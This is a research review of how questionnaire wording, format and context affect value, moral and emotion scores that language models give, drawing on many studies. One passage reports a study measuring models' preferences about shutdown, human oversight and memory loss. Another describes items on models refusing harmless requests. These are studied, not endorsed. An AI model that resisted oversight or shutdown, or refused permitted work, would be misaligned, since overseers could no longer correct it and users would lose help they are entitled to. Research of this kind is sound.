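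The personality and opinion experiments don't show how large the effect would be on value items, and none of these studies involved language models. They do confirm that a change of wording can fail to show up in alpha. They also imply that a researcher who splits PVQ items before giving them to a model can no longer compare the model's scores with human averages from the joined version.

### One claim that bears on two values

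An item can make a single claim and still be relevant to more than one value. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label texts with the values or moral foundations they express. The model linked 17 of the 40 PVQ items to two or three values, but only 4 of the 30 items in the first MFQ to a second foundation.

One of the 17 items, about being curious and trying to understand all sorts of things, counts towards self-direction, but the classifier also linked it to stimulation. An MFQ item that makes fair treatment the first principle of government lawmaking counts towards fairness, but the classifier also linked it to authority. The MFQ item makes only one claim, so it has no second half to remove.

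The two faults can occur separately or together:

| | Relevant to one value | Relevant to two values |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | Being wealthy is important | Laws should above all treat everyone fairly |
| Two claims | Enjoying pleasures is important, and he likes to spoil himself | Loyalty to friends is important, and he wants to devote himself to people close to him |

The item on loyalty and devotion measures one value or two, depending on the theory. In the original theory, both halves express benevolence. The refined theory divides benevolence into dependability and caring, and each half expresses a different one. Splitting the item would produce a separate answer for each value. Splitting can't help with the item on fair laws, which needs a new claim.

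Chen and colleagues had language models rewrite some of the items to remove the unintended value. The item on curiosity became one about forming opinions and understanding things "through careful reasoning". The new wording removes most of the suggestion of novelty, but it also removes curiosity, since a careful thinker need not be curious. Because the new item may measure something else, a different answer to it would be hard to interpret.

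The figure of 17 is also not a count of badly written items, because neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle share some of their motivation and are expected to overlap. The classifier also makes mistakes. Its F1 score was 0.44 on 503 arguments from the United States that people had labelled with values, although it outscored a model trained on such arguments. Chen and colleagues tested what the items are about, which doesn't show how models answer them.

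### Finding out which half a model answers

Jung et al. and Song et al. reworded whole items in their experiments. Neither team compared a model's answer to a double-barrelled item with its answers to the two halves, so their results don't show how models combine claims.

Results from human respondents may not predict how models answer double-barrelled items. A person in a hurry may skip the second sentence of an item, whereas a language model processes every word of the prompt. But a phrase the model processes may still not affect its answer, as Schröder and colleagues showed by altering moral scenarios.

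To identify the rule a model follows, a researcher could build items from interchangeable halves. The first step is to present many single claims in separate sessions and choose some that the model rates near 5 and some that it rates near 2. Combining a high or low first claim with a high or low second claim then gives the four rows of the first table. Write *J* for the average joint answer, with the ratings of the separate claims in brackets. Two quantities distinguish the rules:

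interaction = *J*(5, 5) − *J*(5, 2) − *J*(2, 5) + *J*(2, 2)

dominance = *J*(5, 2) − *J*(2, 5)

| Rule | Interaction | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Both must hold | +3 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | −3 | 0 |
| First dominates | 0 | +3 |
| Second dominates | 0 | −3 |

A model that answers one half of an item on some runs and the other half on others would have the same two values as a model that averages the halves, so the researcher would also need to look at the spread of the answers. Presenting each pair of sentences in both orders would show whether one claim dominates because of its position or its content. If the claim containing "important" dominates in both orders, the cause is probably its content.

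This experiment could be fairly small because the rules make very different predictions. If the interaction varied between sets of items with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 20 sets would give a standard error of about 0.34, small enough to distinguish an interaction of 3 points from 0. A small interaction would be harder to interpret, since a model that averages could also produce one if it avoids the ends of the scale.

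The researcher would learn the rule from the built items, but would also have to present the halves of the real PVQ-40 items separately to learn whether the rule matters there. If a model rates both halves of every item alike, the score is the same whichever half determines it. The three views of wording effects explain such a result differently. A model with a settled attitude to wealth could reject both halves of the item on being rich, and so could a model that recognises greed in each half. A model that favours low numbers would give the same ratings regardless of the content of either half.

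The researcher can use the built items to identify the last of these, answering from habit. A model that does this would give nearly the same rating to an item that joins two claims it should accept and one that joins two it should reject, so *J*(5, 5) and *J*(2, 2) would hardly differ. In practice the researcher would notice this earlier, while looking for single claims that the model rates far apart.

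For the item on foul language, the researcher would have to write a separate statement for each reaction, such as "I feel upset when people use foul language" and "I disapprove of people using foul language". Human raters should confirm that each statement expresses only one reaction. If a model rated the first statement 1, the second 4 and the original item 1, its low purity score would reflect the missing feeling and be weak evidence of its moral judgement.

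## Whether questions about feelings behave differently from questions about values

A model that denies having feelings may give low ratings to emotion items, such as the MFQ-2 item on foul language, for that reason alone. It could think that the shopper in the GASP is wrong to keep the extra change but deny that it would feel uncomfortable in the same position. Many value items don't require a model to claim feelings. A model can agree with "Justice is the most important requirement for a society", from the first MFQ, whether or not it has an inner life, because the item is about society.

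Developers can use training to influence whether a model describes itself as having feelings, so two models with the same opinion of the shopper could get very different guilt scores.

Some value items have this problem too. To answer the PVQ item on having a good time, for example, a model has to compare itself with someone who enjoys things. Whether an item requires judging something or describing oneself may matter more than whether it comes from a value or an emotion questionnaire, and the two distinctions only partly overlap.

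### How often models deny having feelings

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models which creative writing prompt they would choose for their own enjoyment. The models wrote the piece, then rated their experience of writing it on 16 scales, such as cool to warm. They denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of the 4,595 conversations, and 18.0 percent of the final survey answers contained a denial.

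Most models seldom denied having preferences when first asked or having experiences when surveyed later, but some changed sharply between the two questions. Kimi K2.5 gave a denial in 2.5 percent of conversations at the first question and in every conversation at the survey. For GPT-5.1, the figure rose from 5 to 85 percent. A questionnaire may therefore provoke denials that a casual question does not, although the survey also asked about experience instead of preference. DeTure attributes the denials to training but did not compare models before and after it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes evidence from the OLMo models that post-training creates a persona and that a separate process suppresses first-person claims.

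A model's denial that it has feelings is not necessarily untruthful. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience. The models attributed consciousness to people but not to themselves, and classifiers trained on their internal activity gave no clear evidence that these answers were untruthful. But such answers can also depend on the prompt. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), models that denied subjective experience by default reported it after a prompt directed their attention to their own processing.

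Refusals also determine which models end up in a study. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) used a 42-item questionnaire on psychological well-being, but most of the commercial models it tried declined up to 80 to 100 percent of the time. The study therefore covered only three Claude models and one open model, so its results describe models that are unusually willing to answer.

Items that assumed a human life were also adapted. "I enjoy personal and mutual conversations with family members and friends" became "I value engaging in mutual and thoughtful exchanges with others". The new wording describes a value instead of a feeling, so a model that denies enjoying anything could agree with it. The experiment used only the adapted items, so it can't show how much the change affected the answers.

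A model that answers the PANAS but denies having feelings would give the lowest rating to all 20 words. It would score 10 on both halves, the same as a person who currently feels almost nothing.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for such a tendency by giving 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotions, symptoms and values. Each prompt contained one item and no instruction about who was answering.

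They first reduced each questionnaire to one number per model, a weighted sum of its items. The weights came from a factor analysis of the models' answers, or from a principal component analysis when few models had answered every item. The researchers then put the 45 numbers on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis on them to find the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the differences between models.

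This main dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the differences, and the next for 12.0 percent. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the largest dimension among 50 models would have accounted for about 8 percent. The 47.1 percent refers to the questionnaire summaries, and a dimension would normally account for less of the variation in single answers.

Models from the same developer sometimes had very different scores. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52. If the dimension reflects training, it isn't simply a policy that each developer applies to all its models.

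To find out what the dimension meant, the researchers asked three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis to rate 300 items from 1 to 7 on six properties. For 289 of these items, the researchers could also calculate how strongly the models' answers correlated with the main dimension. The table shows how each property related to those correlations, first alone and then in a regression with all six.

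| Property of the item | Correlation alone | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Observable behaviour | −0.227 | −0.093 |
| Beliefs and judgements about other people or the world | −0.052 | 0.036 |
| Dependence on a human body or social life | −0.031 | −0.011 |
| Pleasantness | −0.316 | 0.033 |
| Social desirability | −0.385 | −0.406 |

Of the six properties in the regression, only inner-life content and social desirability had coefficients clearly different from zero. Models at the high end of the dimension tended to give higher answers to items about inner life and lower answers to flattering items. Together, the six properties explained 22.1 percent of the variation between items. The students hardly agreed on how much an item depended on human life, so the result for that property is uninformative.

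The dimension may still affect answers to value items, despite the near-zero result for beliefs and judgements. The result would also be near zero if answers to half of those items rose strongly along the dimension and answers to the other half fell.

### Answering as a typical person

Plisiecki and colleagues also told the models to answer as a typical human and not as an AI. Suppose that models disagree about an item on feeling another person's pain because some claim feelings and others don't. Their answers should become more alike when they no longer have to make that claim for themselves. For each item, the researchers calculated

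ratio = variance between models with the neutral prompt / variance between models answering as a person

The typical variance fell by about 61 percent, and the ratio for the item on feeling another's pain was 13.3. The researchers then scored each model, giving the most weight to items with high ratios. This score correlated at 0.864 with the main dimension, but some agreement is unsurprising because both came from the same neutral answers.

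A simpler possible explanation for the fall in variance is that a request to imitate a typical person gives every model the same target, so the answers should converge on any subject. The item about working until a task is finished, which has little to do with feelings, had a ratio of 15.7. The researchers checked that the differences between items went beyond a uniform convergence, but these differences were only moderately consistent between two random groups of models.

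Two value items, "I seek out pleasure in life" (15.8) and "I value my creativity and individuality" (13.0), were also among the 20 items with the highest ratios. Both are self-descriptions, which suggests that an item's form can matter as much as its subject, and that value scores can also depend on whether a model describes itself in human terms.

Whether models answer every item doesn't depend simply on whether the questionnaire is about values or feelings, either. Of the 50 models, 34 gave a valid answer to every item of the MFQ and 35 to every item of the Schwartz value questionnaire. Only 9 did so for the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, but 41 did for the Beck Anxiety Inventory, which lists symptoms.

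### Social desirability as a rival explanation

Many items about inner life describe distress, so a model that denies them also makes a good impression. The main dimension could therefore largely reflect social desirability. Its correlation of 0.91 with the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire designed to detect flattering self-descriptions, supports this reading.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Plisiecki and colleagues calculated it with the weighted sum described above instead of the inventory's usual score, and the sign of that sum is arbitrary. A high correlation therefore shows that the same models differ from the rest on both measures, but not that they differ by giving desirable answers. The correlations were even higher for questionnaires on empathy (0.95), mindfulness (0.94) and difficulty in regulating emotions (0.93).

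The students' ratings are better evidence because they separate social desirability from inner-life content. Social desirability had the larger coefficient, but inner-life content still mattered among equally desirable items, so both explanations can be partly right. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that developers train models to be agreeable and also not to present themselves as human.

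The direction of the response scales complicates both results. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, whose published form uses 1 for "very true for me". If the researchers kept that order, the lower numbers given by models at the high end meant more agreement with those items, including one about being hurt by criticism. The analysis would then have counted agreement with statements about feelings as evidence against the inner-life explanation. Recoding the answers so that high numbers always mean agreement could change both coefficients.

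### Scores before and after an imagined situation

Most early work on emotions in language models measured how scores change. EmotionBench, which Huang and colleagues built in 2023, measures a model's default score, usually on the PANAS, and then measures it again after the model imagines itself as the main character in a situation. The change is the second score minus the default.

The 428 situations came from psychological research on eight negative emotions, including anger, guilt and fear. In general, the models' negative scores rose and their positive scores fell. GPT-3.5-Turbo's positive scores fell substantially, but its negative scores did not rise on average. These models are now several generations old.

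A change in a model's answers in the expected direction shows that the model can tell which emotion a situation usually causes. Someone who hears footsteps behind them while walking alone at night will probably be afraid, and a reader can work that out without feeling afraid. The instruction to imagine being the main character makes "afraid" the sensible answer whatever state the model is in. If the description of the situation contains the word for the emotion, the model may only have to match that word to one in the questionnaire.

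Huang and colleagues concluded from the results on their less direct scales, such as the GASP, that models could not connect a situation with other situations that arouse the same emotion. The results fit the idea that models match situations to feeling words, but they could also arise because the GASP measures a lasting tendency to feel guilt or shame, which one imagined event might not change in people either. The human participants completed only the PANAS, so the study provides no human comparison for the other scales.

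*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites newer work with similar results, in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly reversed the rise. A model that simply continued the mood of the preceding text would produce the same result. A useful control would be to ask the model how a stranger in the same situation would feel. If it gave the same ratings for the stranger as for itself, the change in its scores would show only that it had understood the situation.

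### Symptom scores in a therapy-style conversation

Context can include a role as well as a situation. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, addressed recent versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and gave them questionnaires on anxiety, depression and other symptoms. Claude declined the role and said it lacked feelings.

The researchers presented each questionnaire both one item per turn and with all items in one prompt. The table shows the scores on the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety measure scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety, and 15 or more indicates severe anxiety.

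| Model | One item per turn | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

When given a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often identified it and then tended to give healthy answers. GPT-4's personality scores were similarly more desirable when it was given 20 items at once. Gemini, however, often continued to report many symptoms after identifying the questionnaire.

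In a later experiment, the researchers always presented the GAD-7 one item at a time and varied the interviewer's manner across 100 sessions. The mean score was 13.1 with a warm interviewer, 14.0 with one who restated the model's answers in the style of cognitive therapy, and 0.04 with a neutral one. With an emotionally distant interviewer, the model scored 0 in 24 sessions and declined every item in the remaining one.

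This effect comes from context, not item wording. The researchers adapted some phrases to suit a language model, such as replacing "over the past week" with "over your recent interactions with users". They did not compare the adapted items with the originals, so they can't show what difference the new phrases made.

The models named the GAD-7 correctly in all 100 sessions, so the ability to recognise a questionnaire doesn't determine the answers. But the recognition test came at the end of each session, so the models may not have been identifying the questionnaire as they answered it.

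What the models said before the questionnaire helps explain their scores. The researchers counted emotional themes in the conversation, such as shame, and technical ones, such as constraints on the model's behaviour. The models raised 1.78 emotional themes per turn with the warm interviewer and 0.27 with the distant one, while technical themes rose from 1.99 to 2.74. With the distant interviewer, the models still described their training and limits but largely stopped using words for feelings. The anxiety scores may have changed with this shift in language.

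Khadangi and colleagues gave the models no value questionnaire, so their results can't show whether emotion scores depend more on the tone of a conversation than value scores do.

### Synonyms of emotion words

Researchers have paraphrased questionnaire items about values and morality, but no one appears to have published an experiment that replaces one emotion word with a near-synonym in an emotion questionnaire and compares a model's answers to the two versions.

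The PANAS allows a rough version of this test without any rewording, because it includes "distressed" and "upset" as separate items (*MAGneT*, 2025). A researcher could present each word in a new session after the same situation and compare the ratings. They should differ less than the ratings for less similar words, such as "upset" and "hostile". The situation is necessary because a model that denies all feelings would give every word the lowest rating, which would make its consistency uninformative.

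"Distressed" can sound more serious than "upset", so a model might accept mild everyday words and reject words that suggest suffering. People would have to rate the same words for comparison.

The closest evidence comes from moral judgements. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, had GPT-5.1 add a feeling to descriptions of everyday conflicts. For example, it put "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" before a statement about buying a puppy from a breeder. Seven models then rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7.

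With Qwen3 8B, positive emotions raised acceptability ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The shifts were much smaller with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and people's ratings did not shift systematically. Remorse raised the ratings although it is a negative emotion, so the models were not responding only to how pleasant a word is. A feeling word can therefore change a judgement, especially in a small model, but these results don't show how a model would rate its own feelings if the questionnaire used another word.

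### Evidence beyond a willingness to use feeling words

A researcher could first measure how much of a low emotion score comes from reluctance to claim feelings. The model would rate two statements about the shopper, "Keeping the money would be wrong" and "I would feel uncomfortable about keeping the money". It would answer once as itself and once as a typical person. Then

reluctance = (judgement − feeling, as itself) − (judgement − feeling, as a person)

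If the model gave ratings of 6 and 2 when answering as itself, and 6 and 5 when answering as a person, the gaps would be 4 points and 1 point, a difference of 3. Its low discomfort rating would then be weak evidence of how seriously it takes the act.

A high emotion score needs a different check because a model can use feeling words without reporting anything about itself. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared the self-ratings of eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, with the models' internal activity. For each of four states, such as happiness, they found a pattern of activity that separated responses written in one mood from those written in the opposite mood. They measured the strength of this pattern during conversations and repeatedly asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9.

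Artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings therefore depended partly on something inside the model that also affects how it writes. This is better evidence than a change in the rating after a sad story, because the conversation stayed the same.

The ratings failed other tests. Even in the cases with a clear positive relation, the pattern explained only 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings when the researchers measured it before asking the question. When they measured it just after the question, it explained 13.6 percent, but by then the pattern could partly reflect the number the model was about to give. A rating was most closely related to the pattern for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The models' ratings of their own state also resembled their ratings of the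 user's state, which suggests the models were partly rating the mood of the conversation. Larger models did no better at reporting a particular state, although the largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

An emotion score would be more convincing if it tracked the model's internal state before the question, changed more with that state than with other states, and differed from the model's rating of someone else. It should also stay the same when a synonym replaces the feeling word. Martorell and Bianchi used only one wording for each state, so their results don't show whether a model would give the same rating for "cheerful" as for "happy".

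## Whether wording effects distort reported value profiles

Researchers use questionnaire scores to support claims that a model scores at a certain level on one value, ranks one value above another, or differs from another model. A change in wording can undermine one of these claims without affecting the others.

### Level, order and difference

Suppose that a model scores 5.0 for benevolence and 4.5 for security on the six-point PVQ scale.

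| Wording | Benevolence | Security | Benevolence minus security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| New word raises every item by 0.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 | +0.5 |
| New word raises only the security items by 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −0.3 |

If a word raises every item by 0.4, the centred scores don't change and benevolence still leads security by 0.5. But if a word raises only the security items by 0.8, security overtakes benevolence, and centring can't undo this because it subtracts the same number from both scores.

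Centring doesn't fully remove a general effect near the top of the scale, because a model that already averages 5.8 out of 6 for benevolence can gain at most 0.2.

A word that affects one model more than another can also change the measured difference between them. Centring removes this shift if the word raises all of a model's answers by the same amount. But the researcher can then compare only the priority each model gives to benevolence, not how strongly each endorses it.

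Wording is most likely to reverse the order of two values when their scores are close. When Huang, Qin and colleagues varied the prompt around the PVQ items, a value score with a mean of 4 had a standard deviation of about 0.37. If the prompt shifted two scores independently by that much, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.52. A true gap of 0.5 would then appear reversed under about one prompt in six, but a gap of 2 points would almost never reverse. Reversals would be rarer if the prompt shifted both scores in the same direction.

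### A political questionnaire reworded in three languages

Political items are a useful test of levels and differences. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* used the 62-item Political Compass, which places respondents on an economic axis and a social axis. Lower scores are further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis. Five models answered it four times in English, Spanish and French, with each item in a separate call.

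The researchers tested whether a model's position differs between languages, first with the official versions and then with paraphrases made by translation through German. The paraphrasing changed 53 of the English items, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. The table shows some of the differences in a model's score between languages.

| Model and axis | Languages | Official wording | Paraphrased wording |
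|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, social | French minus English | +4.18 | +3.82 |
| GPT-4o, social | French minus English | −2.41 | −2.42 |
| GPT-3.5, economic | French minus English | +4.78 | +2.59 |
| GPT-5.2, economic | French minus English | −1.72 | −3.06 |
| Mistral Large, economic | Spanish minus English | −1.72 | −1.56 |
| GPT-3.5, economic | Spanish minus English | +2.13 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, economic | Spanish minus English | 0.00 | −1.47 |

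Most of the large differences between French and English persisted, though some changed considerably in size. The Spanish results were less stable. With the official wording, only Mistral Large was clearly further left on the economic axis in Spanish than in English. With the paraphrases, four of the five models were clearly further left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right.

A few estimates changed direction when the items were paraphrased. For example, GPT-3.5's social score was 0.64 higher in Spanish than in English with the official wording and 0.73 lower with the paraphrases. When the researchers resampled the items, at least one of the two estimates in each case was not clearly different from zero, so the paraphrases never turned a clear difference into a clear difference in the opposite direction.

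The new differences between the Spanish and English results probably come mostly from rewording the English questionnaire. Paraphrasing the English items moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.91 to 2.47 points. With the same rewording, the Spanish-minus-English difference moved left by 0.94 to 2.16 points in four models, roughly as expected if the English scores moved and the Spanish scores mostly didn't. A researcher who used only the paraphrases could easily have attributed the difference to the Spanish language. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so they don't treat the shifts as pure wording effects.

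These shifts are large compared with the differences between models. With the official English wording, all five economic scores lay between −6.28 and −4.87, a range of 1.41 points. Paraphrasing moved one model's score by more than that. Even a shift of 2.47 points would leave every model left of centre in English, so the scores can support claims about a model's general region but not its exact position.

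The ranking of models also changes with language. With the official versions, four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order between English and another language, depending on the language and axis. Some of these pairs had scored almost the same in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, differed by only 0.064 on the social axis. On another political test, scores still differed between languages, but the differences appeared in different models and were sometimes in the opposite direction.

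These results show that a difference between languages can depend on the wording in either one, so a comparison needs several wordings in each. They don't indicate how much paraphrasing would change a benevolence score.

### Stable rankings in value and moral questionnaires

The order of values often looks more stable than their scores. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave the PVQ-RR and the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire to seven models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered as 200 personas with randomly chosen ages, occupations, religions and other characteristics. The order of the dimensions with these personas correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with the order without a persona.

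Personas shifted some dimensions less than others. On the harm and fairness items, about 90 percent of the answers fell on two neighbouring options whatever the persona. In a smaller set of models, PVQ tradition scores ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox ones. This is good evidence that a persona doesn't erase a model's usual order of values, but Lee and colleagues did not reword the items.

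They also tested the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with its items in random order and reported a correlation of 0.77 with the original results, which they took as a sign of stability. But the average scores they list for the five foundations correlate at only 0.49 between the two orders. Loyalty fell from third place to last, and harm's lead over authority shrank from 1.13 points to 0.22. If reordering unchanged items can shift scores this much, results that are stable across personas may still change with the wording.

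Some of the strongest-looking evidence for stable rankings comes from Andersen and Dichas (2026), *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. They gave a Norwegian version of the same questionnaire to six open models and compared the results with answers from 1,282 Norwegians. They ended each prompt with a short cue, such as "Svar:" ("Answer:"), and read the probabilities that the model assigned to the digits 1 to 6. To check whether the cue mattered, they tried four versions of it on two models.

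Kendall's *W* measures agreement between the resulting rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, *W* was 0.963. Three cues gave the same order of the five foundations, and the fourth swapped two of them. For NorMistral 7B, a model specialised in Norwegian, *W* was 0.762. Score levels changed with the cue in both models.

However, both models failed the questionnaire's attention check, which has one item that an attentive respondent should rate low and one that they should rate high. Of the Norwegian respondents, 92.2 percent passed. Qwen 2.5 1.5B tended to give most items a 5 regardless of content. Because Andersen and Dichas averaged over the probabilities of all six digits, nearly identical answers still produced slightly different scores, which they could rank. A ranking based on a difference such as 30.1 versus 30.0 may be repeatable, but it is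 weak evidence of moral priorities.

The rankings therefore show that an answer cue had little effect on the order of scores in one small model that barely responded to the items. They provide no evidence about the effects of synonyms or evaluative terms, because the wording of the items did not change.

Reversing the response scale changed the results of all three models, out of six, that had passed the attention check. Qwen3 8B's chance of passing fell from 99 percent to about 30 percent, apparently because it responded more to a digit's position than to its label. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3 14B still passed, but their squared distance from the average Norwegian profile fell by about half (from 5.42 to 2.80 and from 8.98 to 4.42). A researcher could therefore have reached very different conclusions about how close Qwen3 14B is to Norwegians, depending on which end of the scale meant agreement.

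### How much of a preference belongs to the instrument

To find out how much a measured preference depends on the way researchers ask for it, Hung kept the models and the subject matter the same and changed the whole instrument. The subject was 15 outcomes that a model might accept or avoid, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Eight models responded to five kinds of prompt, with five repetitions:

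- a choice between two outcomes;
- a prediction of what the model would choose between them;
- a task in which the model collects points until an attached cost becomes too high, with the cost given in numbers;
- the same kind of task with the cost described in words;
- a direct request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome against another.

Of the study's 11,528 responses, 11,400 came from these prompts and 128 from open-ended interviews that yielded no scores. Each prompt gives a different kind of number, so Hung put the scores from each model and instrument on a common scale. This removed all differences in overall level, so the results concern the order of the outcomes. Hung excluded three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, because too many of their answers were unusable, which left five models.

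| Source of variation | Share | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | The order that models and instruments share |
| Instrument × outcome | 29.7% | Changes in the shared order from one instrument to another |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% | A model's own order, as far as it holds across instruments |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 18.6% | Changes in a model's own order from one instrument to another |
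| Repeated runs | 31.1% | Variation between answers to the same prompt |

To calculate how much of the difference between models depends on the instrument, Hung divided the variance of the three-way interaction by the sum of that variance and the model-by-outcome variance:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

So 87.6 percent of what distinguished one model's order of preferences from another's changed with the instrument. The same calculation for the order that the models share gives 0.3124 / (0.3124 + 0.1883) = 0.62. Most of the shared order therefore also changed with the instrument, though it was more stable than the differences between models.

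The range reported with the main result, 0.777 to 0.934, comes from repeating the calculation leaving out each instrument in turn, each model in turn, and four outcomes that one instrument graded differently, so no single part of the data produced the result. The range is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't show how much the share would vary with new models or instruments. In simulated data with no instrument effect, 95 percent of the estimates were below 0.365, so chance is unlikely to explain the observed 0.876.

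Comparing the five instruments doesn't give an estimate of a wording effect, because they differ in their tasks, answer formats and scoring. Hung planned to vary the wording as well but used only one version. The average order of the outcomes from the choice task correlated at 0.99 with the order from the prediction of that choice. The two cost tasks, one with numbers and one with words, correlated at 0.86. The choice task did not agree with the two cost tasks, with correlations of −0.29 and 0.01. Changing the description within a task seems to affect the order less than changing the task does, although averages over models can hide large changes in a single model.

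Reliability also varied by outcome. The generalizability coefficient was 0.89 for preferences about human oversight, but zero for weight deletion and for memory between conversations. For a model's whole profile, it was 0.35 with five instruments and five runs, and 0.05 with one instrument and one run. Researchers can therefore compare models on oversight but not on memory, a difference that an average reliability figure would not show.

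### Item wording compared with other changes

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager and colleagues found that changing the wording of personality items usually shifted answers less than changing the instruction or the option labels did. For the Big Five items, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the five-point scale, depending on the model.

A difference of half a step per answer doesn't necessarily change a gap of 0.5 between two values. The measure ignores direction, so increases and decreases on different items can cancel in a scale's mean. Among these small models, stability increased with size for Llama and Qwen, but the larger Ministral and Gemma models were less stable than the smallest ones. The study supports checking the whole prompt, but it doesn't show how far a frontier model's value profile would move.

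*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which asked models about traits of different countries, also found that rewording the questions mattered less than changing the context in which a model is deployed. Rewording produced significant shifts in 10 percent of the tests on single decisions, compared with 37 percent for a change of context, and the average change in rank was about a third as large. Rankings still differed significantly between wordings for 34 percent of the country-trait pairs, so the paper seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing when it describes it as incidental noise.

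The best evidence that capable models can ignore paraphrasing comes from medical decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on cases in which two courses of action served different values. The researchers rewrote only the phrases that expressed those values, changing 20 to 100 percent of their words. They also repeated the original text and wrote versions with the opposite meaning, such as one in which a patient prefers treatment B instead of treatment A.

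The models' decisions changed sharply only when the new wording reversed the meaning. This rules out that the models were overlooking the phrases, a concern raised by the altered moral scenarios of Schröder and colleagues. However, the models had only two options, so a paraphrase could have made a model less sure of its decision without changing it. On a six-point item, the same influence could lower the answer by a point.

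### A questionnaire written for language models

If questionnaires written for people suit models badly, items written for models might produce scores that match their behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about language models' habits, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers or agreeing too readily with users. The items used phrases such as "I tend to" and avoided "I feel", so a model could agree without claiming to have feelings.

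Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times in new conversations. A factor analysis of 240 items grouped 100 of them into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each trait, and the same five appeared when Contreras analysed the two halves of the runs separately.

The models then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary requests, which gave 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all of these replies for the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

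| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and ratings by models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The scores were reliable but barely matched behaviour. Guardedness is the clearest case because people could observe it more reliably than any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

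Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models, its correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance. The correlation also seems to reflect an impression of unnecessary detail more than length, since self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a reply. The 20 requests may have given models few opportunities to show some traits, which would weaken every correlation.

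More suitable items therefore did not close the gap between self-report and behaviour. This result doesn't show what carefully paraphrasing a value item would achieve, because Contreras changed what the items were about and did not run a controlled test of paraphrases. The questionnaire also measured conversational habits rather than values. Its results are still a reason to be cautious about format, because statements and short scenarios written for the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07.

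### Published claims that survive

The safest published result is the broad order of values, with universalism and benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. This order held across the prompts and languages that Huang, Qin and colleagues tested, and models' rankings mostly stayed the same when Song and colleagues disguised the PVQ items. These findings support claims about how models answer value questionnaires but not about how they write, because profiles based on response probabilities were quite different.

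The exact order of values with similar scores is much less reliable. A 0.2-point lead for benevolence over security in one wording is weak evidence that benevolence ranks higher, because modest changes to a prompt can move a score by more than that.

A strong wording effect can shift scores without changing the order of two values that are far apart. In Aksoy's data, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.90 for care and 2.79 for equality in English. If "virtue" had raised the answers to the two care items that contain it by 2 points each, removing it would lower the care mean by 0.67 points, to 4.23, which is still above the equality score.

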